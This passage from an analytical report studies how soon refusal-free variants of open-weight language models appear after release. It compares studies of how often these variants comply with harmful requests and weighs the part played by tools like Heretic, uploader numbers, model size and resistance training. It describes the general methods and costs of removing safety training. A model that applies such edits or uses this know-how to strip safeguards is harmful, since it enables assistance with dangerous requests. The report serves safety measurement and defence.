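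The first refusal-free variant of Llama 2 7B appeared about a day after the model's release in July 2023, so for small, popular models the delay could shrink only by hours after that. Records that give only the date can't measure such a change reliably. A variant published twelve hours after a 15:00 UTC release would count as one day, but after a 02:00 UTC release it would count as zero, the same as a variant published after two hours. The Hub's own timestamps, where they survive, are precise enough to distinguish these cases.

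The delay could shrink much more for models whose first refusal-free variant took weeks or months to appear. A useful measure of these longer delays would be the share of models with no variant after 30 days. In 2026 that share is two of six, and both models have more than two trillion parameters. The largest 2023 release in the series has 70 billion, so neither has a 2023 counterpart of similar size.

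## How well the early variants work

Many public refusal-free variants comply with most harmful requests and keep most of the original model's ability, but nobody has shown that this is usually true of the first variant of a release. Uploaders could therefore be publishing sooner without releasing a working model any sooner.

### Tests of public variants

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand, avoiding the standard public test sets because uploaders may have used those to make their variants. All but three of the prompts were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 then classified the answers. Sokhansanj also labelled 300 of them by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied.

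The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, counting partial answers as compliance. One unmodified model, a distilled version of R1, complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%.

Size made little difference to compliance. A variant with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth of the 20, ahead of several much larger ones, and a compressed copy ranked second. All 20 could run on a single 96-gigabyte accelerator, though, so this may not hold for models as large as Kimi K3.

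Sokhansanj favoured large models and those from the previous six months when choosing what to test, and did not set out to test first uploads. At least one high scorer was a merge that included another tested variant, so it must have come out later than that variant. The 80% figure therefore reflects the variants available in autumn 2025, after people had had time to improve on early attempts.

Public variants did better still in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, for which Young gave 972 harmful prompts to eight abliterated releases of five models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals and harmful answers, labelled 6.4% of the answers as refusals. The ten unaltered models in the study refused 80.2% of the time.

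The worst release, a variant of Qwen3.8-27B, refused 26.4% of the prompts, while the other seven averaged about 3.5%. Another public variant of the same model refused only 1.4%.

The page for the weaker variant reports no refusals in 100 prompts. A model that refuses a quarter of requests would almost never score zero out of 100 by luck, so the gap must come mainly from differences between the two tests. The uploader's figure counts refusal phrases at the start of each answer, and the software that made the variant used the same 100 prompts to choose among possible edits. Young used new prompts and a judge that read more of each answer.

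Chance also affects how good an upload is. When Young repeated the same edits on two small Qwen models, changing little except the random starting point, the refusal rate moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25. Two uploaders who run the same software could therefore publish different variants. Some edits don't reduce refusals. One of Young's left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90.1% of the prompts, compared with 89.3% before. Young published that model with most of the others from the study, so anyone counting variants by searching for "heretic" would include it.

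The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark tests whether models will assist terrorist activity. Its pilot included two publicly available models with their refusals removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, or roughly 90 each, which is enough to show that these two had little refusal left but not how typical they are of refusal-free models. Compliance across the models rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one, so an unaltered model can look much closer to a refusal-free one if the prompts sound innocent.

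### Refusal phrases and whole answers

The easiest way to measure refusal is to search each answer for phrases common in refusals. Young compared a list of 33 such phrases with WildGuard's labels on the same answers. For the eight public releases, the phrase search found refusals in 22.9% of full answers and WildGuard found them in 6.4%. If a variant had to refuse less than 10% of the time to count as working, the average release would qualify by WildGuard's labels but not by the phrase search.

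Most of the extra refusals found by the phrase search were probably answers with warnings. The search flagged about 1,780 of the 7,776 answers, but WildGuard classified only about 300 of those as refusals. A model may supply everything the user asked for and then add that the activity is illegal, and the search flags the answer because "illegal" is one of its markers. A similar pattern, labeled hedged compliance in the terrorism pilot, made up 15% of all answers there.

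Searching only the start of the answer removes many of these warnings. Across the 42 models that Young edited for the main comparison, the phrase count was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's on full answers but only 0.5 points higher on the first 100 tokens. The second gap is so small because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For a single model, the two figures still differed by seven points on average.

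*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), a study of four editing tools and 16 models, also found that disclaimers caused most of its disagreements, and concluded that phrase counts can underestimate how well an edit worked. Phrase counts can also overestimate it, because a reply that changes the subject without apologising contains no refusal phrase. Software that picks the edit with the fewest refusal phrases may favour edits that produce such replies.

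The judge, WildGuard, is also imperfect. Young didn't have people check its labels, and nobody has validated it on models edited this way. In earlier research that Young cites, WildGuard's agreement with human labels was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for phrase matching, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard's 6.4% is therefore the better of the two estimates, but it could be off by several percentage points.

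### Willingness and ability

A model that answers every question can still give poor answers. The eight public releases in Young's test responded to about 94% of the prompts without refusing, but one automatic classifier labeled only about 75% of all answers harmful, and WildGuard labeled 62% harmful. The rest included evasive or harmless answers. Even a harmful answer may contain instructions that don't work, and these classifiers can't establish whether they do.

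In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsensical and another 0.6% were errors. Most variants are therefore not broken, although their fluent answers can still be wrong.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately and then multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

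The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions it gets right, on related but mostly harmless topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a tendency to refuse couldn't lower the score.

The researchers removed the refusals themselves, from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, so their results show what is possible rather than what uploaders achieved. In the Llama models, compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from under 5% in most cases to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Multiplying these accuracies by a compliance rate of 95% gives 0.52 for the smallest and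 0.81 for the largest. This qualifies the finding that size made little difference, because a small variant may comply as readily as a large one but give fewer correct answers.

The measure inflates the scores of weak models. With four options per question, a model that guessed every answer would get 25% right, so it would score 0.25 if it answered every request. After a correction for guessing, accuracy was about 40% for the smallest Llama model and about 80% for the largest. The measure also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge could overstate the danger.

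Retraining the Llama models to remove refusals typically lowered their scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration left those scores almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores showed no such difference, so an uploader who checked only those would have missed the damage. Dombrowski and colleagues retrained finished instruct models on small sets of examples, so the damage may have been different in the tuned base models of 2023.

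Popular abliterated variants do lose some accuracy. One variant of Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, scored 83.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 84.4% for the original. That difference may be noise, and a user would be unlikely to notice it. The variant also scored about six or seven points lower, depending on the scoring method, on questions where a common belief is false, which means it repeats more misconceptions than the original.

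The best public releases in Young's study lost less than a point on average across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. But one experimental edit lowered Gemma 4 31B's scores by 21 points on average, and by 53 points on one of the coding tests. A quick check of how much the edit changed the model's first word had shown nothing unusual, so an uploader relying on it could have published a badly damaged model without knowing.

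Abliteration can also make a model more optimistic in economic decisions, a change that doesn't show up as lost ability. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, an abliterated Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and an abliterated Qwen model did so 7.4 points more often. Poorer instruction-following didn't explain the shift, and no version showed any real skill at forecasting.

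### Dating the first variant that works

A verified lag would be the time from the release of a model's weights to the upload of the first variant that passes a fixed test of both willingness and ability. Suppose a variant passes if it refuses at most 10% of harmful prompts and loses at most five points of ability, and a hypothetical model has three variants.

| Invented variant | Days after release | Prompts refused | Ability lost | Result |
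|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 1 point | Fails on willingness |
| B | 4 | 2% | 20 points | Fails on ability |
| C | 9 | 3% | 1 point | Passes |

The lag to the first upload is one day, but the lag to the first verified variant is nine. If uploaders in 2023 had withheld attempts like A and B and published only C, the first-upload lag would have fallen from nine days to one by 2026, even though a working variant still took just as long.

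Something similar may have happened with Qwen3.8-27B. The only known test of its first widely used variant is the uploader's own. The other early variant refused 6 of 20 prompts, a sample so small that the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. By November 2026, Young had tested a variant that refused 1.4% of prompts and had lost almost no ability. The verified lag for this model is therefore between one day and about three and a half months, too wide a range to support any claim about a trend.

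To narrow it, a researcher would test each release's variants in order of upload until one passed. The files must be those public on the date in question, not later replacements. The researcher would also need to compare each variant with its own original, since a variant of a 2023 model would fail any standard of ability set for 2026. For the tuned base models of 2023, the fairest comparison is the developer's own chat model of the same size, where one exists.

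The prompts and settings may also have affected the results. Uploaders may have used public test prompts to make their variants, and developers may have trained newer models to refuse the same prompts. Young found that 44 of the 972 harmful prompts matched ones in the dataset used to make the study's edits. Young also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen3.8-27B normally does before answering and cut answers off at 512 tokens. These choices made the comparison between models fair, but models may refuse more or less often in normal use.

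Testing small models would take a modest amount of computing time. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* puts a full test of ability for one 7-billion-parameter model at four to six hours on a graphics processor. At that size, testing the original and one variant for each of a dozen releases from 2023 and a dozen from 2026 would take roughly 200 to 300 hours, plus the time for the harmful prompts and for any variants that fail.

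No known study has run the same test on the first refusal-free variant of each model. Young came closest, testing public variants of models released between 2024 and 2026, but used them as reference points for the study's own edits and didn't look for each model's first variant. Results from separate studies don't establish a trend either. The share of harmful prompts that variants answered or didn't refuse rises from 69% in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* to 80% in Sokhansanj's test and 94% in Young's, but each study used its own variants, prompts and judge, and those differences may explain the whole rise.

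## Whether better tools and more uploaders explain the change

People publish far more refusal-free variants than they did in 2024, and the automated tool Heretic accounts for much of the increase. But Heretic appeared in late 2025, when popular models were already getting variants within days, so it can't have reduced the shortest lags by much. Better tools and more uploaders probably made more difference to less popular models, which might otherwise have gone months without a variant or never had one.

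### The rise in production

10a Labs counted 3,471 original variants published on the Hub between January 2024 and early March 2026, excluding repackaged copies. Producers published about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

Producers adopted Heretic immediately. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* lists no variants made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Producers made about 106 other originals without Heretic that month, slightly more than the earlier average, which suggests Heretic added to the existing supply instead of replacing it.

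In early 2026 Heretic accounted for 54% of the 338 originals a month, or roughly 180, and other methods produced about 155. Other methods may therefore explain about a quarter of the increase. This estimate is rough because the figure of 89 a month from before Heretic is an average over nearly two years, and production may have been higher towards the end of that period. Still, the surge doesn't look like the continuation of an older trend. Sokhansanj, whose monthly counts run to August 2025, noticed growth slowing towards the end and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models. Part of the later rise could also come from easier detection, since a keyword search easily finds pages that name Heretic.

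Wider interest in Heretic came after the surge in new variants. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by a co-founder of the AI security company Alice, charts how many GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. The count was near zero in October 2025 and rose steeply only after February 2026, reaching 17,800 by mid-April. Heretic was therefore producing most new variants about three months before it became widely known. A fairly small group of early users probably made most of those variants, and 10a Labs stopped collecting data too soon to cover the wider adoption.

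The tenfold growth in abliterated models that NPR reports, to over 6,000 by May 2026, is harder to interpret because the total probably includes many repackaged copies. To reach 6,000 originals by mid-May, producers would have had to publish about 1,100 a month after 10a Labs stopped counting, more than three times the earlier rate. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a total of more than 6,500 for July, but it covers models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Three labels should find many more models than one, so the two counts probably used different methods, and the difference between them is a poor measure of growth from May to July.

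### Who the new producers were

The number of producers in the 10a Labs survey grew from about 640 before Heretic to at least 1,055. These totals are cumulative, so they include people who published one variant in 2024 and then stopped. The number of new producers per month, which is more informative, rose from about 29 to about 92.

10a Labs credits Heretic with this expansion, but its other figures suggest the tool was only part of the cause. Heretic's users averaged 4.6 models each. If that average counts only models made with Heretic, about 180 people produced the roughly 820 Heretic variants in the survey. Even if all 180 were newcomers, they would be fewer than half of the 415 new producers. The rest must have used other methods or left no record of what they used.

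Heretic seems to have more clearly affected how much each person published. Users of an older abliteration library averaged 3.5 models each, and people who retrained models on data without refusals averaged 2.1. Both groups had up to 26 months to publish, while Heretic's users had less than five. About 49% of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used retraining methods.

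### Lags before and after Heretic

Upload dates for four models fill some of the gaps in the record for 2024 and 2025, and they don't show a long lag. If Heretic had greatly shortened the lag for popular models, it should have been much longer for those released before November 2025 than for later ones.

The most useful case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) dates the release to 5 August 2025. PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* lists a compressed copy of a refusal-free variant, created on 7 August. The copy's listed source is a variant by huihui-ai, which very probably existed by then. Because gpt-oss came only as instruct models, somebody must have removed its refusal training within about two days, three months before Heretic was released. PromptLayer shows 52,000 downloads for the copy, so the variant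 was probably widely used, although its first-month download count is missing.

The table compares these cases with the smaller models from other years that have the best-documented dates. Where only the month of release is known, the table lists the longest lag that month allows.

| Model | Weights public | Earliest variant found | Heretic available | Lag to first upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18 July 2023 | 19 July 2023 | No | 1 day |
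| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 December 2023 | 14 December 2023 | No | 6 days |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 19 September 2024 | No | At most 18 days |
| Command R7B | December 2024 | 14 December 2024 | No | At most 13 days |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 2 July 2025 | No | At most 31 days |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | By 7 August 2025 | No | At most about 2 days |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 or 3 April 2026 | 3 April 2026 | Yes | At most 1 day |
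| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | Yes | 1 day |

Of the new dates, the one for Command R7B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, is the most certain. The commit history in huihui-ai's *c4ai-command-r7b-12-2024-abliterated* (2024) dates the file upload to 14 December, and the model's name gives its release month. The other two variant dates come from a hosting company's listings, *huihui-ai/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated* and *huihui-ai/Huihui-Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506-abliterated*, and may be the days the uploader created the repositories. Young gives the release months for both original models.

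Young's records also narrow the estimated lag for Gemma 4 31B, which was previously zero to two days. Google created the model's repository on 11 March 2026, but the repository's public history begins on 2 April with a commit about preparing for release. A variant was listed on 3 April, so it came at most a day after the weights.

Of these models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B make the fairest comparison. They are similar in size, both releases were prominent, and the variants of both were made by removing refusals from an instruct model. The lag was at most about two days for gpt-oss-20b, which came out before Heretic, and one day for Qwen3.8-27B, which came out after it, so Heretic can have saved only about a day. It may have saved no time at all, because one of the two Qwen3.8-27B variants from 15 August 2026 was made by retraining, which Heretic doesn't do.

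Mistral Small 3.2 might be a slower case. Its variant appeared 2 to 31 days after the weights, depending on which day in June the weights came out, and another producer may have published one sooner. If the lag was near the top of that range, Heretic could have noticeably shortened it for models like this one, which were well known but had less publicity than gpt-oss.

The variants of all four models from 2024 and 2025 trace back to one account, huihui-ai. The sample is therefore biased, because it excludes models that the account ignored. The pattern also suggests that one skilled producer was enough for a popular model to get a refusal-free variant soon after release. Automation helps beginners more than it helps someone who already has working software and practice.

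### Coverage of other models

A producer called MuXodious used Heretic to publish variants of models from 72 families in 79 days. By comparison, huihui-ai published 192 original variants over the more than two years covered by the 10a Labs survey. MuXodious's range is good evidence that automation widened coverage, because few people would have spent days manually modifying a model that hardly anyone had asked for.

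The survey doesn't give the age of those models or say how many already had variants, so we can't calculate lags from this burst of activity. The burst could even have raised the average lag. Suppose three models got their first variants after one, two and three days, and a fourth still had none after 600 days. The average of the completed lags is two days. If someone then uses an automated tool to make a variant of the fourth, the average rises to about 152 days, although nobody has become slower. The share of new models that get a variant within 30 days of release avoids this problem, because a late variant of an old model doesn't affect it.

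More of the largest models also appear to have variants than was first thought. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that one account was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, on a page whose address specifies K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's weights for K3.1 Pro were public by 5 November, so the model should now be counted among the releases that had a variant within about a week, not those with no known variant. Nobody has shown that this variant works. If it counts as a first upload, five of the six dated releases of 2026 had one within about a week, and only Qwen3.8-2.4T still has none. The median lag to first upload stays between one and five days.

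The same account had also published at least two versions of GLM-5.3, one of which Hugging Face removed in early October. Another uploader had already released a variant of that model in August. The later versions increase the number of variants on the Hub but don't change GLM-5.3's lag, and much of the growth in variants could come from later versions like these.

### How more uploaders shorten the wait

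Even if no individual works faster, the first variant tends to arrive sooner when more people are trying to make one. Suppose n people start on the same model on the day of its release and work independently. Suppose also that each person's finishing time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days. The chance that one person hasn't finished by day t is e^(−t/m), and the chance that none of them has is that figure multiplied by itself n times:

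chance of no variant by day t = (e^(−t/m))ⁿ = e^(−nt/m)

The time until the first variant also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of m/n, where m is the average time per person and n is the number of people. If each person takes 20 days on average, ten people will produce the first variant after an average of two days, and forty people after half a day. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finishes unusually early.

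If the number of producers working on each model rose in proportion to the total, growth from 640 to 1,055 producers would cut the expected wait by 39%, for example from two days to about 29 hours. Monthly output, which rose 3.8-fold, may be a better guide to how many people are active at once. If the number of active people rose by the same factor, a two-day wait would fall to about 13 hours.

The formula almost certainly predicts too short a lag for popular models. With 1,055 people and a mean of 20 days, it predicts a first variant after 27 minutes, less time than many people would need to download a large model. The real lag can't be shorter than the time it takes to download, alter, check and upload the files. Llama 2 7B's one-day lag suggests that the lag for popular models was probably near that minimum by 2023, so extra uploaders could shorten it only slightly.

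#### Shared delays

Producers are also not independent, because they often rely on the same software. If it can't handle a new model, they all have to wait, as Hartford did with Mixtral. With a shared delay of c days, the expected time to the first variant is c + m/n. If the software takes one day to support a new model and each person then needs 20 days on average, the first variant is expected after three days with ten people and after a day and a half with forty. Four times as many people halve the wait, but without the shared delay, it would fall by three-quarters. Better tools may therefore help most when their maintainers support new models quickly, because that removes a delay for everyone.

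Some uploads aren't separate attempts. Two of the three known variants of Kimi K3 are probably copies of the third, so the three probably represent a single attempt.

#### Different targets

The formula uses the number of people working on a particular model, but producers work on many models. Suppose 40 producers each pick one of 20 new models at random. Each model gets two producers on average, but the chance that a given model gets none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 80 producers, that chance falls below 2%. More uploaders would mainly reduce the number of models that nobody alters, and MuXodious appears to have had this effect.

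Real producers favour widely used models rather than choosing at random. 10a Labs gives this as the reason for their interest in Alibaba's Qwen series. If newcomers choose models that several people are already working on, they can barely shorten the lag for those models, which is already near its minimum, and they don't shorten it at all for neglected ones.

#### A few prolific accounts

Production is very uneven. In the 10a Labs survey, 61% of producers published a single variant, while 22 accounts made 31% of all originals, or about 49 each. When people work at different speeds, the expected time to the first variant is:

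1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₙ)

Here m₁ is the first person's average time, m₂ the second's, and so on. Suppose one experienced producer takes two days on average and 50 occasional ones take 500 days each, because they rarely work on any given model. The first variant arrives after about 40 hours on average. Doubling the number of occasional producers cuts this to 34 hours, while adding a second experienced producer cuts it to 22. These speeds are invented, but they illustrate how hundreds of newcomers can have less effect on the lag than one more account like huihui-ai.

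Heretic could still help explain the change if it turned newcomers into frequent producers, and its users did publish more models per person. But the survey reports only how many models people made, not how soon after a release they published them.

### OLMo-2-32B and low demand

The American non-profit institute Ai2 published the instruct model OLMo-2-32B in March 2025, and Young found no third-party abliteration of it. By November 2026 the model had gone at least 19 months without one, although anyone could have used Heretic to make one for about the last 12 of those months.

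The likeliest reason for the absence is that few people wanted a refusal-free OLMo-2-32B. OLMo's main attraction is that Ai2 publishes its training data, which matters to researchers but not much to someone who wants a chatbot that never refuses. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the absence, since one of Young's own direct edits reduced the share of harmful prompts that the model refused from 83.2% to 3.6%. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of similar size, was no easier to alter in the same way, yet Young could choose from existing public variants of it and tested two.

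The model's successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, came out in December 2025, shortly after Heretic, and does have a public variant, which refused only 0.7% of Young's harmful prompts. Heretic may have led to this variant by making it easier to produce, or the newer model may have attracted more interest. Nobody seems to have since made a variant of the older model. People may use automated tools mainly on new releases, leaving older models that are no longer used without a variant.

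Young searched for abliterations, so the search could have missed a variant of OLMo-2-32B that was retrained, deleted or given an unrecognisable name. The lag of more than 19 months therefore applies only to abliteration. But if that figure is right, having more producers would not have shortened the lag unless at least one of them had taken an interest in this model.

User requests can also determine when work begins. Around the start of 2025, Hugging Face users were asking huihui-ai to abliterate particular models, including SmallThinker-3B-Preview and LG's EXAONE series. The account's activity page shows the SmallThinker request as two days old and a variant of that model as updated one day ago, so huihui-ai apparently responded within about a day. If a request like this comes a month after a model's release, the lag between release and variant will be about a month, even though the producer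 needed only a day.

### From upload to wide use

Much of a variant's spread after upload depends on redistributors, who make compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the producers in the 10a Labs survey also repackaged models, so most relied on other people to do it. The compressed copies reach people who would never have found the original or could not have run it.

Compressing the models is much more concentrated among a few accounts than producing them. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies in the survey, and one of them, mradermacher, made 36%. In Sokhansanj's earlier data, mradermacher's repositories accounted for 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total.

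Redistributors can change the lag to the first widely used variant even if nobody removes refusals faster. Suppose a newcomer uploads a variant one day after a model's release, and it gets 200 direct downloads in a month. A well-known producer uploads another on day six, and it gets 300 direct downloads and 2,000 more through redistributors' compressed copies. Only the second variant reaches 1,000 downloads in 30 days, so the lag is six days. If a redistributor had also copied the newcomer's variant and added 800 downloads, the lag would have been one day.

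Established producers benefit most from this system. The survey's average was 2.4 copies per original, but other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 variants, or more than nine each, compared with about two for everyone else's. Some of this difference may be due to huihui-ai's choice of popular models. But if familiar names attract copies regardless of quality, a newcomer who publishes first will often lose the wide audience to a slower, better-known account. Having more producers would then shorten the time to the first upload more than the time to wide use.

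Redistribution was also fast before Heretic arrived. In 2023, a copy of Hartford's Mixtral variant appeared the same day as the variant itself, and the gpt-oss-20b copy also came quickly. For popular models, redistributors therefore had little delay left to remove.

The audience for variants was also growing before then. 10a Labs found that developers created about 30 applications a month built on uncensored models in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the surge in production, and 10a Labs links this to improvements in Ollama that made the models easier to run. Many of these developers weren't using the latest releases. Hartford's Dolphin series, which dates from 2023, is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

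## Whether model design, size or defensive training slows removal

Some models keep more of their refusals than others after the same edit, so the choice of model could lengthen the lag regardless of the tools uploaders have. Researchers have also trained models to resist removal, with some success in the laboratory. But none of the dated releases shows that a model's design or defensive training delayed its first refusal-free variant by more than a few days. Size also matters, mainly because it limits who can run the variant.

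### Older and newer models under the same edits

The developer of Heretic has written that standard abliteration is usually easy on older models but tends to fail on the latest ones. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart. Young ran the same automated search on every model, with 100 attempts per method, and kept the attempt that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's response to harmless prompts too much. WildGuard then classified each edited model's responses to the same 972 harmful prompts used for the public variants described earlier.

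The methods fell into two classes. Direction-based edits suppress one or a few refusal directions, as ordinary abliteration does. Optimised edits adjust the weights until harmful requests produce activity more like that of harmless ones, without looking for a direction. The table shows how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points. A minus sign means the newer model refused less.

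| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

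Resistance did not rise across the board. The last two columns contain four minus signs, and in each of the four larger pairs, at least one method left no more refusal on the newer model than on the older one. Some of the increases also reflect a higher starting point. Qwen3.8-27B refused 13.1 points more than its predecessor before editing, so a gap of 10.7 points after direction-based edits doesn't suggest that its refusals were harder to remove.

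The OLMo pair is the best evidence of greater resistance. The two models refused about equally often at first, but the newer one refused 36.9 points more often after direction-based edits. This was the only increase in the table that clearly exceeded run-to-run variation by both of Young's estimates. The 14.2-point gap for the small Qwen pair disappeared when Young reran the search from a different random starting point. Gemma's 4.7-point increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the 772 prompts from public test sets, the newer Gemma refused 6.8 points less often.

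Across the four larger pairs, the average increase after direction-based edits was 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to +40. Four pairs are too few to establish a general trend. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training, so even the OLMo result can't be credited to better refusal training alone.

Testing only one abliteration method can make a model look more resistant than it is. One direction-based edit failed to reduce refusals in Google's Gemma 4 31B, but the optimised edit cut them to 0.6% of the prompts.

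### Why leftover refusal is not a delay

Young measured how much refusal remained after a fixed amount of searching, whereas the lag is the time until somebody succeeds in removing it. If 100 attempts give a poor result, an uploader can make more, accept greater changes to the model or switch methods. For the larger models, a search on a single accelerator took a median of 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimised one. Ten of the slower searches would take about 13 and a half hours, so even a tenfold increase in effort would add less than a day if an existing method eventually worked. A long delay would require a model on which every known method failed, so that somebody had to invent a new one.

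A model that refuses more after an edit can still get a public refusal-free variant sooner. One direction-based edit left OLMo-2-32B refusing 3.6% of the prompts and Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 65.0%, yet only Olmo-3.1-32B has a known third-party abliteration, probably because few people wanted the older model. Public variants of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B also refuse much less than the best versions Young made, so the study's figures are an upper limit on the refusal that a determined uploader would leave.

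### Susceptibility across 24 models

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one abliteration procedure to 24 models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. Their employer, Cracken AI, wanted a model for authorised hacking exercises, so they tried to remove only the refusals of cybersecurity requests.

Model size was a poor predictor of how much refusals fell. They fell by 22.8 points on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 but not at all on the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. Within the Qwen3 series, they fell by 38.9 points on the 8B model and by only 1.4 on the 14B model. These results would be very unlikely if larger models were inherently harder to alter.

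Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the method of safety training the strongest predictor, but their evidence is weak. They say one reinforcement-learning method consistently gives small drops of 5 to 8 points, but Qwen3-8B was trained that way and dropped 38.9 points. All the models in that group are from the Qwen3 series, so any effect of the method can't be separated from the effects of other features those models share.

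A model that this study calls "resistant" may still lose its refusals to other methods. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove Mistral Large's refusals, though those tools remove them on every subject. Their procedure barely affected a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, but one of Young's edits cut the refusal rate of Mistral Small 3.2, which is the same size, from 73.6% to 4.0%. Qwen3-14B seemed nearly immune to their procedure, but huihui-ai had published an abliterated copy of it. The study also counted refusals by searching for 31 kinds of phrase, which can misjudge altered models.

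### Mixture-of-experts models

A large mixture-of-experts model may have hundreds of sub-networks in every layer and uses only some of them for each piece of text, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights. If several sub-networks contribute to refusal, the others can compensate for an edit that changes only some of them. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that refusal was spread more widely in mixture-of-experts models, especially the largest, so edits to a narrow part of the network no longer worked well. Editing tools must also support the format in which the developer stored the sub-networks, which may differ between designs.

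The measured effect is small, despite these good reasons to expect extra work. Hadetskyi and colleagues put 8 of their 15 dense models (53%) and 4 of their 9 mixture-of-experts models (44%) in the most susceptible group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those four mixture-of-experts models include the two largest models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

The clearest delay caused by the mixture-of-experts design was Hartford's wait for software that supported Mixtral, but the total time from release to variant was still only six days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, had a variant within about two days. There are no accounts of uploaders waiting because of this design for the other dated releases. It may have delayed some of them by hours or days that nobody recorded, but there is no evidence of a delay of weeks.

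### Size as a hardware cost

Very large models are expensive to store, move and run, whether or not their refusals are hard to remove. According to Unsloth's guide to running Qwen's latest models, Qwen3.8-2.4T takes 4.9 terabytes of storage at full precision. Its smallest compressed version takes 397 gigabytes and needs at least 450 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.8-27B takes 56 gigabytes at full precision, and a compressed copy runs in about 17 gigabytes.

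Transferring the files also takes time. On a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading 4.9 terabytes takes about 11 hours, and uploading an altered copy of the same size takes just as long. At a tenth of that speed, the two transfers would take nine days. For the 27B model, each transfer takes under eight minutes on the faster connection. An uploader could save time by publishing only a compressed copy, but for the largest models, file transfers alone can account for a lag of a day or more.

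The number of parameters is only a rough guide to these costs. Kimi K3 has more parameters than Qwen3.8-2.4T, but its published weights take up less than a third of the space because Moonshot AI released them in a more compact format. That may be one reason K3 had a variant within six days while none is known for the Qwen model. But it can't explain a wait of more than 115 days, since anyone with a modest budget could rent the storage and finish the transfers within a couple of weeks.

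Only one person has to alter a model, and only once, possibly on rented machines, but everyone who uses the variant needs enough hardware to run it or a company to host it. Hadetskyi and colleagues used about 600 accelerator-hours for their whole experiment, an average of 25 for each of the 24 models. A hobbyist could pay for that much computing and still be unable to run Kimi K2 at home.

Size should therefore lengthen the lag to wide use much more than the lag to the first upload. A chart that combined the two lags would make large models appear to have stronger refusal training when they only had fewer potential users. Young's comparison doesn't show how hard the largest models are to alter, because none of its models has more than 32 billion parameters.

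### Training a model to keep its refusals

Most proposed defences are designed to keep a model refusing after someone edits it. They differ in when the developer applies them and in how they affect the signal that abliteration relies on.

#### Safety during pretraining

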